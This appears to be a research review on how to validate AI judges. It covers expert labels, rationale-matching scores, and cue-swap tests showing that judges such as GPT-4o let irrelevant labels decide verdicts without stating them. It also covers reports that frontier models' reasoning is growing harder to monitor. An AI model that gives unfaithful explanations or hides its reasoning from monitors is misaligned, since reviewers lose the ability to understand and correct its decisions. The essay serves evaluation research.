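The scores from 2025 are now out of date. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on the six problems of the 2026 IMO, in which Claude Fable 5 earned full marks. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3, but many still scored well. GLM 5.2, for example, scored 32 points out of 42 with the report's own agent software.

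Grading has changed too, and people now often review work after a model has marked it. In the AutoFyn test, a frontier model audited each of another model's runs, and three past IMO medallists then reviewed the audits. This uses the experts' time efficiently, but it is closer to an approval check than to the double marking of 2025.

MathArena, a benchmark project that shares authors with *Proof or Bluff?*, made a similar change. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team graded solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with a jury of language models and then reviewed every solution by hand. Reviewers could read the jury's explanations "to speed up this process". They still found disagreements, so they were not simply approving the jury's marks. They traced many of the disagreements to small problems in the wording of the marking schemes, which had misled the AI judges. But because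 the reviewers had seen the explanations, their agreement with the jury on other solutions is weaker evidence for the jury than it would be if they had marked blind.

Independent marks still reveal large differences between judges. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven model graders with experts on university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick approved nearly three-quarters of the flawed proofs. The model graders were generally too generous in combinatorics but stricter than the experts in complex analysis, where they took off marks for missing standard steps that the experts often let proofs omit. A single average for leniency would have partly hidden these opposite errors.

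The complex analysis result also shows a limit of independent agreement. The comparison reveals that the experts and models applied different standards, but someone still has to decide whether a student or researcher may skip that step.

### The cost and quality of human labels

The main objection to this view is that it requires independent expert judgment, which is scarce and unreliable. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in June 2026 for which paid experts spent two days at Harvard marking AI-written proofs. Williams, quoted in the article, calls this work "kind of a painful, thankless task". The experts accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

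Human labels are expensive, so validation samples are often small. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges to decide whether models' advice fitted the social norms of different countries. Three people each labelled 35 responses, given the same information as the judges. All three labelled the same 20 responses, so the check covered only 65 different responses, while the judges labelled about 170,000. The human labels matched one judge 85.7% of the time and the other 86.7%. Even if all 105 labels were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would run from about 78% to 91%.

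Supporters of independent labels can reply that a small unbiased sample is still more useful than a large biased one. The sample also showed that most of the disagreements came from the judges being too strict, because people agreed with 96% of the labels that marked a response as fitting the norm. An approval rate alone would not have shown this. Approval doesn't always take much less work either, since a reviewer who checks a rationale properly also has to read the answer.

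The objection that people make mistakes is harder to answer. In OpenAI's studies of critiques, people working alone missed many of the planted flaws. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites agreement of about 90% between human graders who only mark solutions right or wrong, and predicts lower agreement on a seven-point scale. Its ideal is several graders, a rubric and a process for settling disagreements, which makes good labels even more expensive.

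The reply depends on how the judge's mistakes are related to the human marker's. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of two-way verdicts, a marker is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so they agree 74% of the time. The marker's errors make the judge look worse than it is, and a developer who knows the marker's error rate can correct for them. If the marker instead copies the judge's mistakes, agreement makes the judge look better than it is. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where an imperfect reference standard understates a test's accuracy if the two make independent errors and overstates it if their errors are correlated. For a developer deciding whether to rely on a judge, underestimating its accuracy is usually safer than overestimating it.

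Even if the marker never sees the judge's output, the two may still make related mistakes. A fluent proof with a well-hidden gap may fool both. Unaided labels are also a poor test of a judge that is better than its markers, because it is marked wrong whenever it catches something they missed. This is likely to happen more often as AI systems take on harder work.

The independence argument requires a reference that the judge has not influenced, but this need not be a human label. A bug deliberately planted in a program meets the condition, and so does a proof that software has checked in a formal language such as Lean, however difficult the mathematics. Essays, medical advice and most other open-ended answers have no comparable reference, so for these the view still depends on human labels.

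Independent agreement can also reward a judge that is right for the wrong reason. Suppose a judge fails a proof for a nonexistent error in step 3, while the human marker fails it for a real gap in step 7. The comparison counts this as a success, although the judge missed the gap and may pass the next proof that contains one. Somebody has to read the judge's reasons to catch the mistake.

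## The view that reasons should be checked one by one

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI judges rightly reject a proof but give the wrong reason. Experts checked 888 AI-written proofs and recorded where the flawed ones failed. Eleven models then judged the same proofs and explained their verdicts. On average, the models rejected 57% of the flawed proofs, but they rejected only 45% with an explanation that matched the experts' account of the error. About one in five correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

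The problem was worse for some judges than others. A judge that rejects more proofs has more chances to be right by luck. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73% of the flawed proofs but gave a matching reason for only 55% of the full set. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 38%, but nearly always for a matching reason (35% of the full set).

Results like these support a middle position between approving a judge's reasons and ignoring them. On this view, developers should compare verdicts with independent labels and also test the reasons. They can compare the judge's reasons with ones that people wrote independently, or check whether each claim is true, rather than rely on a reviewer's general impression that a rationale is reasonable.

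### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 1 March to 1 May. Answer A gives 61 and shows the count for each month. Answer B gives 60 because it counts only 30 days in March. Two judges choose A. The first writes that B miscounts March, and the second writes that A is longer.

Both judges get full marks when only their verdicts are compared. Reviewers might approve both rationales too, since the second judge is right that A is longer. But a person who compared the answers independently would probably have written down the mistake about March, and only the first judge's reason matches that.

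The second judge may fail when the longer answer is the wrong one, but otherwise it can do fairly well. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected people's preferences between pairs of answers in seven languages, along with their reasons. In the comparisons it used to study length, people preferred the longer answer about 60% of the time. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have agreed with them that often without reading either answer.

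A wrong reason can also do harm directly if another system acts on it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Netflix that checks short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. When the judge rejects an explanation, the model that wrote the explanation receives the judge's reason as an instruction for the next draft. If the reason is wrong, the model may change something that was fine and leave the real fault in place.

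### How Rationale Consistency works

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a score called Rationale Consistency for how well reasons match. They started from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compare two answers to a request and explain their preference. GPT-5 split these explanations into separate points, merged repeated ones, and removed vague remarks and points on which people contradicted each other. The finished set has 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. The researchers read 93 of the lists of points and found them faithful to the original explanations.

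The judge reads the same request and answers, lists five reasons in order of importance, and gives its verdict. Fixing the number stops a judge from scoring well by listing as many reasons as it can.

Another model, Qwen3 Plus, then compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 to 1 by how fully one of the judge's reasons covers it. A reason that identifies the same problem with the same key evidence scores 1, while a vague reason, such as calling an answer illogical without saying where, scores 0. Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human point, so one sweeping criticism cannot cover several. If the reasons could be paired with the human points in different ways, Qwen3 Plus uses the pairing with the highest total score.

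The score for a comparison is its total mark divided by the number of human points. Rationale Consistency is the average over all N comparisons:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k),

where S_k is the total mark for comparison k and H_k is its number of human points.

In one published example, a user asked for adverts for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters and a mention of playing a game in advance. People listed four problems with the two answers. The first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer, as the people had. o3 named every problem except the hashtags, so it scored 0.75. o3-mini named none of them and scored 0. It praised the second answer's emoji and clear labels, and noted that the answer described its adverts as under 100 characters.

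### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored much lower on reasons. The best of the 19 models reached a Rationale Consistency of only around 0.4, though stronger models released since may score higher.

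A low score does not prove that a judge's reasons were bad, because the judge gets no credit for a valid reason that no human wrote down. Mikhailov and colleagues give the same warning about the human reasons in their benchmark. False reasons also do not lower the score. A judge that gives five reasons can invent the last two and still score a perfect 1 if the first three match all three human points.

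Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Elsewhere in AI safety research, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue different goals later. A judge that relies on formatting may have no such hidden goal and may simply have learned a shortcut.

### Training judges on their reasons

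Wang and colleagues also tested whether better reasons go with better verdicts. They trained two copies of the same model as judges. They rewarded one copy whenever it chose the answer that people preferred. For the other, they multiplied this reward by a measure of how well its reasons matched the human points, so it got nothing for a wrong verdict and little for a right verdict with poor reasons.

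During training, the two judges did about equally well on verdicts, so their accuracy did not show how their reasons were changing. The judge trained only on verdicts gave vaguer reasons. The share that cited concrete evidence fell from 94% before training to 45% afterwards, and its Rationale Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. In the judge also trained on reasons, the share rose to 99% and Rationale Consistency rose to 0.37.

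The verdicts did differ on other tests. The table shows results for the larger of the two models the researchers trained. RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure how often a judge picks the better answer. For the last two rows, the researchers used each judge to train another model, then scored that model's answers on a benchmark called Arena Hard v2.

| Test | Judge trained on verdicts only | Judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
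|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Arena Hard v2, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The gain in creative writing is too large to be noise, but the gain on hard prompts could be noise. Arena Hard also uses an AI judge, so its scores are not independent evidence of what people would prefer.

This is some of the best evidence for the middle view, because the reasons revealed a weakness that accuracy during training did not. However, the second judge learned from several written points per comparison instead of a single preference, and that extra information might have improved its verdicts whether or not it used the reasons it wrote down.

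Kong, Tan and colleagues found a similar benefit at Netflix without retraining the judge. They had a model rewrite the rubrics in response to the judge's mistakes. In one version they gave the model only wrong verdicts, and in the other they also gave it correct rejections with wrong reasons. The second version caught more bad explanations on the two criteria that had room for improvement, although on one of them it also rejected more good explanations.

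### When a reason is substantive

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) sets out a rule that does not need a list of human reasons. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether a rationale names a substantive difference between the answers. It passes rationales that identify a specific fault in the rejected answer, such as a factual error, a logical flaw or missing key information, or a specific strength of the chosen answer that the other lacks or has less of. It fails rationales that only call one answer more accurate, or that rely on surface features such as brevity, formatting or a confident tone. Under this rule, the judge that noticed the mistake about March passes, and the one that cited length fails.

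The rule is stricter for the researchers' own benchmark, where every wrong answer contains a planted error and a rationale passes only if it identifies that error. In a sample of 700 rationales for correct verdicts, 89% passed.

Li and colleagues score only rationales for correct verdicts because they want to measure the quality of explanations separately from accuracy. The rule also requires an explanation of why the chosen answer is better, which makes little sense if the judge chose the worse one.

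This restriction can make a weak judge look better than it is. On a set of difficult items, GPT-4o-mini's rationales passed 75% of the time, but only about 27% of its verdicts were right. Li and colleagues therefore also multiply the two figures, which gives the share of all items with both a right verdict and a supporting reason. The result is about 20% for GPT-4o-mini and 77% (0.897 × 0.857) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pass rates are rough because the researchers checked few rationales on these items. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's 75% runs from 25% to 100%.

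### Checking each claim

A developer can also check whether each claim in a rationale is true. Unlike matching, this gives credit for a valid reason that no person thought of, and it exposes invented faults.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a model that marks proofs. A marker rewarded only for the right score could report faults that did not exist in a flawed proof and still earn full reward. They therefore used experts' ratings of the marker's comments to train a second model, which checked whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the marker's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, but its scores were no more accurate, so a test of the scores alone would have missed the improvement. However, the quality ratings came from the second model, so the marker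 may partly have learned to write comments which that model rated highly.

Claim checkers also make mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of a model that checked claims in AI answers about heart disease. Fewer than half of the claims it rejected were false. In 113 cases, a second model wrongly rejected the same claim, so a second AI opinion would not have caught these mistakes.

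Finding what a judge left out requires a human-written list of faults or a planted error, because even a perfect claim checker can check only the claims the judge made. Both methods are difficult to apply to favourable verdicts because there may be no fault to name. *Solver to System* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can recognise broken simulation code, therefore excludes correct verdicts on working code from its test of reasons.

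### Reasons that the judge states but does not use

A judge may give the reasons that people would give even if something else decided its verdict. If a judge that favours the first answer happens to find a real fault in the second, its rationale could match the human list and pass both Li and colleagues' rule and a check of every claim. Training on human reasons could make this more common, since it rewards a judge for writing them.

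One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows that a judge's reasons can contradict its verdicts even when most of its verdicts are accurate. When they added the rewards for verdicts and reasons instead of multiplying them, the judge did slightly better on the two accuracy benchmarks, averaging 85.5% instead of 84.6%. But 16.5% of its rationales contradicted its verdicts, compared with 0.9% under multiplication. Multiplying the rewards makes the reasons support the verdict, but it does not ensure that the judge based its verdict on them.

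A verdict can also be wrong when its rationale supports it. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' rationales without seeing the answers and say which answer each rationale supported. When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human preference, readers could still recover that verdict from 87% of the rationales. Comparing the rationales with human reasons was more informative. On a scale of 0 to 100, rationales scored 36 to 39 for covering the human reasoning when the verdict agreed with the human preference, and 21 to 23 when it did not. Some gap is expected, because an argument for answer A will seldom repeat someone's reasons for preferring answer B.

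Defenders of the middle view can reply that a specific, true reason at least shows that the judge can detect the fault. A judge that only measured length could not have named the miscounted month. The reason is also useful to a student correcting a mistake or a model revising a draft. But neither reply shows that the reason affected the verdict. Showing that requires experiments, such as adding an irrelevant cue.

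### Using a model to match reasons

In most of these studies, one AI model checks another's reasons, so the checker's judgments may seem to need validating too. The usual reply is that deciding whether two sentences make the same criticism is easier than deciding which of two answers is better. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the scores hardly changed. This shows only that the matching is repeatable, and the researchers did not report comparing it with matching by people.

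Others have made that comparison. At Netflix, trained raters independently compared 300 pairs of reasons, and the matching model agreed with them 98.6% of the time. Kong, Wu and colleagues report 96.7% agreement between their model and experts on the proofs. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

Li and colleagues' check is weaker. One person reviewed 120 of their model's decisions and agreed with 92% of them. In all ten disagreements, the model rejected a rationale that the person would have accepted. The person could see each decision before making their own, so the researchers treat their kappa of 0.83 as an upper bound. The same lack of independence weakens approval checks of judges.

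A blind check can be small. For *Solver to System*, an expert assessed 20 explanations without seeing the AI judge's assessments. Ten came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge found incorrect claims in six of those ten, and the expert in four. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), which compares AI-written peer reviews concern by concern, adds a second pass that rechecks the matches and looks for missed ones. The checker does not see the overall results, so it cannot favour matches that would improve them.

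Collecting human reasons is still expensive, and Wang and colleagues name this as the main limit on their method. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each comparison, giving preferences and reasons on five criteria. At their pay of $25 an hour, each comparison cost about $5, so a validation sample of 300 would cost about $1,500, not including any review of the annotators' work.

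## Do the stated reasons report what moved the verdict?

A rationale can pass every check on its content and still leave out what decided the verdict. Researchers look for such omissions by adding irrelevant cues, such as a false date, to the judge's input.

### The cue-swap test

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six AI judges this way. They took a question with two answers and added a label for each answer at the end of the prompt, for example that the first dates from 2025 and the second from 1950. The judge chose an answer and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the two labels, left every other word alone, and asked again. They had made up the labels, which therefore carried no real information about the answers.

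They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Besides dates, they tried labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, and for the source of the text, such as a human or a language model. The judges ran with randomness turned off, so any change in a verdict came from the labels.

The main measure is the shift, which is the difference between two rates:

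shift = (how often the first answer wins when its label is "new") − (how often it wins when its label is "old").

In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study with only two judges, GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% of the time when it was labeled old, a shift of 30 points. Its verdict must therefore have changed on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, and possibly more, because changes toward the answer labeled old cancel changes toward the one labeled new. Yet no rationale from either judge mentioned a label of any kind.

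The 2026 version gives the same 30-point figure for GPT-4o, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it. The four judges added in 2026 are from other families and vary more in what they mention. The table shows some of the 2026 results.

| Judge | Labels | Task | Size of shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New or old text | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
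| Qwen3-235B | New or old text | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old text | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old text | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Male or female author | Factual answers | 2 | 0% |

A reader can't tell whether a label affected an AI judge's verdict from whether the rationale mentions it. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, which affected its verdicts a great deal, or the author's gender, which barely affected them. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its rationales on factual answers, although ethnicity hardly changed its verdicts.

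Even Qwen3-235B's 57% for dates is hard to interpret, because it covers all the rationales, including those for pairs where the date made no difference. It does not show how often the judge named the date when the date changed the verdict. GPT-4o's zero is clearer, because it covers every verdict that the date changed. Qwen3-235B also mentioned dates much less often when it judged stories, though dates moved those verdicts almost as much, so a judge that seems to disclose its reasons on one task may not do so on another.

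Each test used 100 pairs, so shifts of a few points may be noise. The gender labels moved no judge by more than six points, and not in a consistent direction. Chance can't plausibly explain a shift of 30 or 70 points.

### Could the judge have had a good reason to use the label?

A defender of the judges might say that the labels had some relevance. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown author. GPT-4o favoured answers labelled "expert" over those labelled "unknown source" by 18 points. If an evaluator adds this information to the prompt, a judge might reasonably take it into account.

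This defence could justify the verdicts, but a faithful rationale would still have mentioned that GPT-4o relied on the date. The defence is also weak for short stories, since it is hard to see why one from 2025 should beat one from 1950 so often.

A better defence is that the rationales were incomplete rather than false. GPT-4o may have found real strengths in both answers and used the date to decide between them. A brief rationale that praises the winner's clarity could then be true. It would still mislead a reviewer who wanted to know why that answer won, because the judge would have chosen the other answer if the labels had been swapped.

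The test format may also have encouraged unfaithful rationales. Marioriyad and colleagues told the judges to write the number of the chosen answer before the reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the verdict. The MT-Bench prompt, in contrast, puts the explanation before the verdict.

### Cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn this kind of test into a formal requirement, which they call cue invariance. Let *X* be the texts that the judge compares, *C* the irrelevant cues shown with them, *r* the verdict and *e* the explanation. Let φ(*e*) be some measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. A judge is cue-invariant if, for fixed texts,

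Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*), and

E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*].

The first equation requires that the cues don't change the probability of each verdict, and the second that they don't change the average value of the measured property. Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge could ignore every label and still favour long answers without mentioning length.

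A judge can also fail cue invariance while giving a faithful rationale. For example, an answer's date might change both the verdict and the rationale, with the judge writing, "I chose this answer because it is newer." To detect an unfaithful rationale, researchers need to know both that a cue moved the verdict and that the rationale left it out.

In the experiments, which had five conditions, judges compared two summaries of the same document. Labels attributed each summary to either a language model or older software that extracts sentences from the document.

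| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The correct labels |
| Flip | The labels the wrong way round |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carried no information |
| Reveal-After | The reversed labels, then the correct ones |

In most of the tests, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right verdict was a tie. Any consistent preference that appeared when the summaries were labeled would have to come from the labels.

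The labels' effect on verdicts is less clear than it first appears. When the judges gave a verdict directly, all of the measured movement was toward the summary the labels favoured if the labels were correct, but almost none was if they were swapped. A judge that was simply biased toward one label should have moved toward the other summary after the swap. The figures are also shares of the movement that occurred, so a judge that changed very few verdicts could still score 100%.

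Tapwal and colleagues also found that the judges rewrote their explanations even when the reversed labels left the verdict unchanged. They report an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). That is surprisingly large, since their formula would give about 0.5 for two unrelated texts. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines. Either way, some rewording is normal, because almost any change to a prompt can change a model's phrasing.

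A more useful result is that a cue could apparently shape two judges' reasons even when it did not change their verdicts. The researchers compared each new explanation numerically with descriptions of the two labels. Among unchanged verdicts, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25–35% of Llama 3.1 8B's matched the label that the test favoured, against 10% or less for the other three judges. The meaningless badge had a similar effect on Mistral and Llama.

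All five judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It covers only summaries, and its measures of explanations depend on the software that compares the texts. The method is useful, but the results give little evidence about how often a large, current judge behaves this way.

### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a three-step method, Proof-Before-Preference, for tying the verdict more closely to the reasons.

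1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to a supporting passage, and the judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

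The biggest difference appeared in the Reveal-After condition, where judges saw the correct labels after giving their verdicts. They changed 76–85% of the verdicts they had given directly, but only 5–22% of those they had reached with the evidence-first procedure.

Part of this improvement probably came from ties. Without labels, the judges almost never declared a tie when they gave a direct verdict, even though the summaries were equivalent. They had no good reason to pick the winners they did, so it is unsurprising that they later changed their verdicts. With the evidence-first procedure, they declared a tie in about 82–94% of cases. A tie was correct for these pairs, but a judge can also produce stable verdicts by declaring one whenever a difference is hard to see.

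A label could also affect which passages the judge quotes as evidence, because the published prompt shows the labels while the judge is writing its notes. Locking the notes only stops the judge from changing them later to suit a verdict.

Another version asked the judges for more detailed reasons on the same four criteria before they decided, but did not fix the evidence. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition or gave it a more confident tone, 8–14% of verdicts in this version moved toward the altered summary, compared with 4–11% of direct verdicts and at most 2% under the evidence-first procedure. Reviewers might well find criterion-by-criterion reasoning more convincing than a short explanation, even though the verdicts that came with it here were easier to sway.

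### When the rationale presents the cue as a merit

GPT-4o's rationales left out the date. A judge can also mention an irrelevant cue and describe it as a strength. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found this with citations in a study of three newer judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

The researchers made pairs of answers with the same content and added citations to only one answer in each pair. One pair answers whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and give the same evidence, but the cited version repeats that evidence in a block that looks like a list of references.

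The judges could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. GPT-5.5 instead chose the cited version 85.8% of the time and never chose the plain one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the cited version 50.9% of the time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

Length does not explain the preference. When Zhao and colleagues padded an answer without adding citations, all three judges nearly always preferred the shorter version. When they added only the names of sources, GPT-5.5 chose the longer version 58.8% of the time. The names seem to have made the answer look more trustworthy, although they added no evidence.

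Nearly all the rationales for choosing a cited version referred to its sources or citations. In Zhao and colleagues' summary, these rationales described the cited answer as "more supported, verifiable, or traceable". A reviewer might easily approve such a reason, because people usually want answers to name their sources. To see the problem, the reviewer would have to compare the two answers and notice that they contain the same evidence.

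Here the rationale may be faithful, since it names the factor that seems to have produced the verdict. But a reason people approve of may not be a good reason for this particular verdict, and making the judge's rationales perfectly faithful would not solve that problem.

The rationales alone do not prove that citations decided the verdicts, because GPT-5.5 also mentioned citations in 96.5% of its rationales for ties. The better evidence is that it often chose one of two answers that differed only in their citations.

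The preference is a mistake if the developer wants to measure only whether the answer is correct, because the two versions should then tie. But a clearly cited answer may deserve to win if readers need to trace each claim to a source. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction. A reviewer asked only whether the reasoning is reasonable may not know which standard applies.

Telling judges to ignore citations removed the preference but could also make them miss real differences. The researchers made 100 further pairs in which both answers were correct but the cited one left out a step in its supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the uncited answer in 91 of them. With an ordinary prompt, the three judges chose it at least 99.5% of the time. When a stricter prompt told them to consider correctness first and use completeness only as a tiebreaker, Claude chose it 71.5% of the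 time and DeepSeek 79%, while GPT-5.5 remained at 99%. Most of the verdicts that no longer favored the uncited answer were ties.

This is also a reason for caution about the evidence-first results. Tapwal and colleagues mostly tested pairs for which a tie was correct, so their experiments do not show how well the procedure detects a moderate difference in quality. Zhao and colleagues got better results with a related method, in which the judge first reduces each answer to a standard record of its claims, evidence and gaps, without the citations, and then compares the records. On the 100 pairs with a missing step, the judge chose the better answer 97–100% of the time. The method costs more than five times as much as a single verdict, and the judge may already be doing much of the evaluation in the first stage, when it records what is missing.

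### Evidence that reasons can affect verdicts

A judge's stated reasons can sometimes affect its verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared thirteen judges under two conditions. The judges had to explain themselves before giving a verdict in the main experiment, and gave only the verdict in the follow-up.

The researchers swapped the order of the answers and measured how often a judge's verdict failed to reverse. For pairs of clearly different quality, ten of the thirteen judges were less consistent when they gave no explanation. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of inconsistent verdicts rose from 22% to 36%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 7% to 8%.

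For pairs of similar quality, seven judges became less consistent without explanations and six became more consistent. One of those six, a version of DeepSeek-V3, went from 47% inconsistent verdicts to 35%. Writing an explanation therefore helped most when the answers were easiest to tell apart.

A related experiment is better evidence that the content of the reasons matters. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by about 16%. They suggest that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. If so, written criteria can make a judge apply the same standard to each pair, though that standard may be poor.

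Greater consistency does not show that the stated reasons were the ones that affected the verdict. Writing an explanation gives the model more text to work with before it answers, which might improve consistency even if the explanation is incomplete. Some of the judges, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are designed to reason before they answer, so a prompt that forbids an explanation may not remove all of their reasoning.

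Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, directly tested the effect of specific reasons on three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models made lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, rather than acting as judges. Without interference, they included an expected name, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time.

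The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying to leave that name out. Some of these sentences included a plausible excuse, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others included an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. The expected name appeared in only 7–44% of answers, depending on the model and the excuse, so the written reasoning did affect what the models answered.

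But when the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models often gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. When the inserted reason was plausible, Qwen3-8B disclosed it 14% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-235B 71%. When it was absurd, the rates were between 1% and 18%.

A judge may likewise write out its reasoning before the verdict and give an explanation afterwards. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that the reasoning can affect the answer even when the later explanation omits it. A developer who shows reviewers only the explanation may therefore be showing them the less informative of the two. The experiment is unusual, though, because the models had to account for reasons that someone else had inserted.

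Reading the reasoning a model writes before its verdict does not solve the problem either. Hao and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models gave biased answers without mentioning the source of the bias in their reasoning. Reasons written before a verdict can influence it, but so can factors they don't mention.

### Visible reasoning in frontier models

Recent research suggests that the strongest models' written reasoning may become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models can solve more hard problems without showing any reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what appears in their reasoning when testers ask them to. The institute still finds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring models.

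In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI link the ability to reason without writing to improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If that link continues, the ability will grow as models improve, even if no developer aims for it.

A stronger AI judge could give better verdicts but less informative reasons. A weak judge may need to write out a calculation to mark a mathematics answer, so a mistake in the calculation is likely to affect the mark. A stronger judge may recognise the right answer without writing anything, then write an explanation for the reader. It is uncertain how far this already happens in grading, because comparing two essays is a different task from finding an answer.

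### Artificial labels and older judges

The size of the shifts that Marioriyad and colleagues found is a poor guide to how many ordinary verdicts are wrong, because people running real evaluations are unlikely to tell the judge that an answer dates from 1950. The researchers also placed the labels at the end of the prompt, where they were hard to miss, and chose labels that seemed likely to have an effect.

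An artificial label is better suited to testing faithfulness because, if swapping it changes the verdict, the label must have mattered. GPT-4o did not mention the label, which shows that its rationales can omit a decisive influence. There is no obvious reason this would happen only with artificial labels.

Citations are also a more realistic cue, because many AI systems add them to their answers. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test on 1,000 pairs of answers whose differences in citations and wording had arisen naturally. GPT-5.5 chose the more heavily cited answer 93.5% of the time, even more often than in the artificial pairs. Claude and DeepSeek did so only 23–25% of the time. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 of these pairs, and both judged the answers equally correct in 183.

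The age of the judges is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and the small models in Tapwal and colleagues' study are far behind the best models of late 2026. Developers may have trained some of these biases out of newer judges, and the weak effect of gender labels shows that a judge need not respond to every cue. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger judge, and its preference for citations shows that it can still be very sensitive to presentation, but it mentioned the citations in its rationales. These studies don't show how often the newest judges leave a decisive cue out of their stated reasons, so developers would have to run cue swaps on their own judge to find out.

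### Right verdicts with unfaithful reasons

People who approve an unfaithful rationale have not approved what decided the verdict, but the verdict may still be right. On at least 30 pairs of answers, GPT-4o changed its choice when the date labels were swapped, and neither rationale mentioned the date. If one answer in each pair was better, one of the two verdicts was right and the other was wrong.

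On these pairs, GPT-4o therefore gave unfaithful reasons for as many right verdicts as wrong ones. It argued for both answers at different times and never mentioned what had changed. A reviewer would normally see only one of the two arguments.

The more closely an unmentioned cue is related to quality, the less often it leads to a wrong verdict. If good answers in a test usually contain citations, a judge that favours citations will often be right. The judge will start to fail when a weaker system learns to add citations too. A developer who had approved the rationales from the original test would have no warning of this.

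The cue may also matter only when the answers are close in quality. When Zhao and colleagues gave one answer a clear factual error, the judges chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, even when the wrong answer had the citations. This bias may matter little to a developer who uses a judge only to catch obvious errors.
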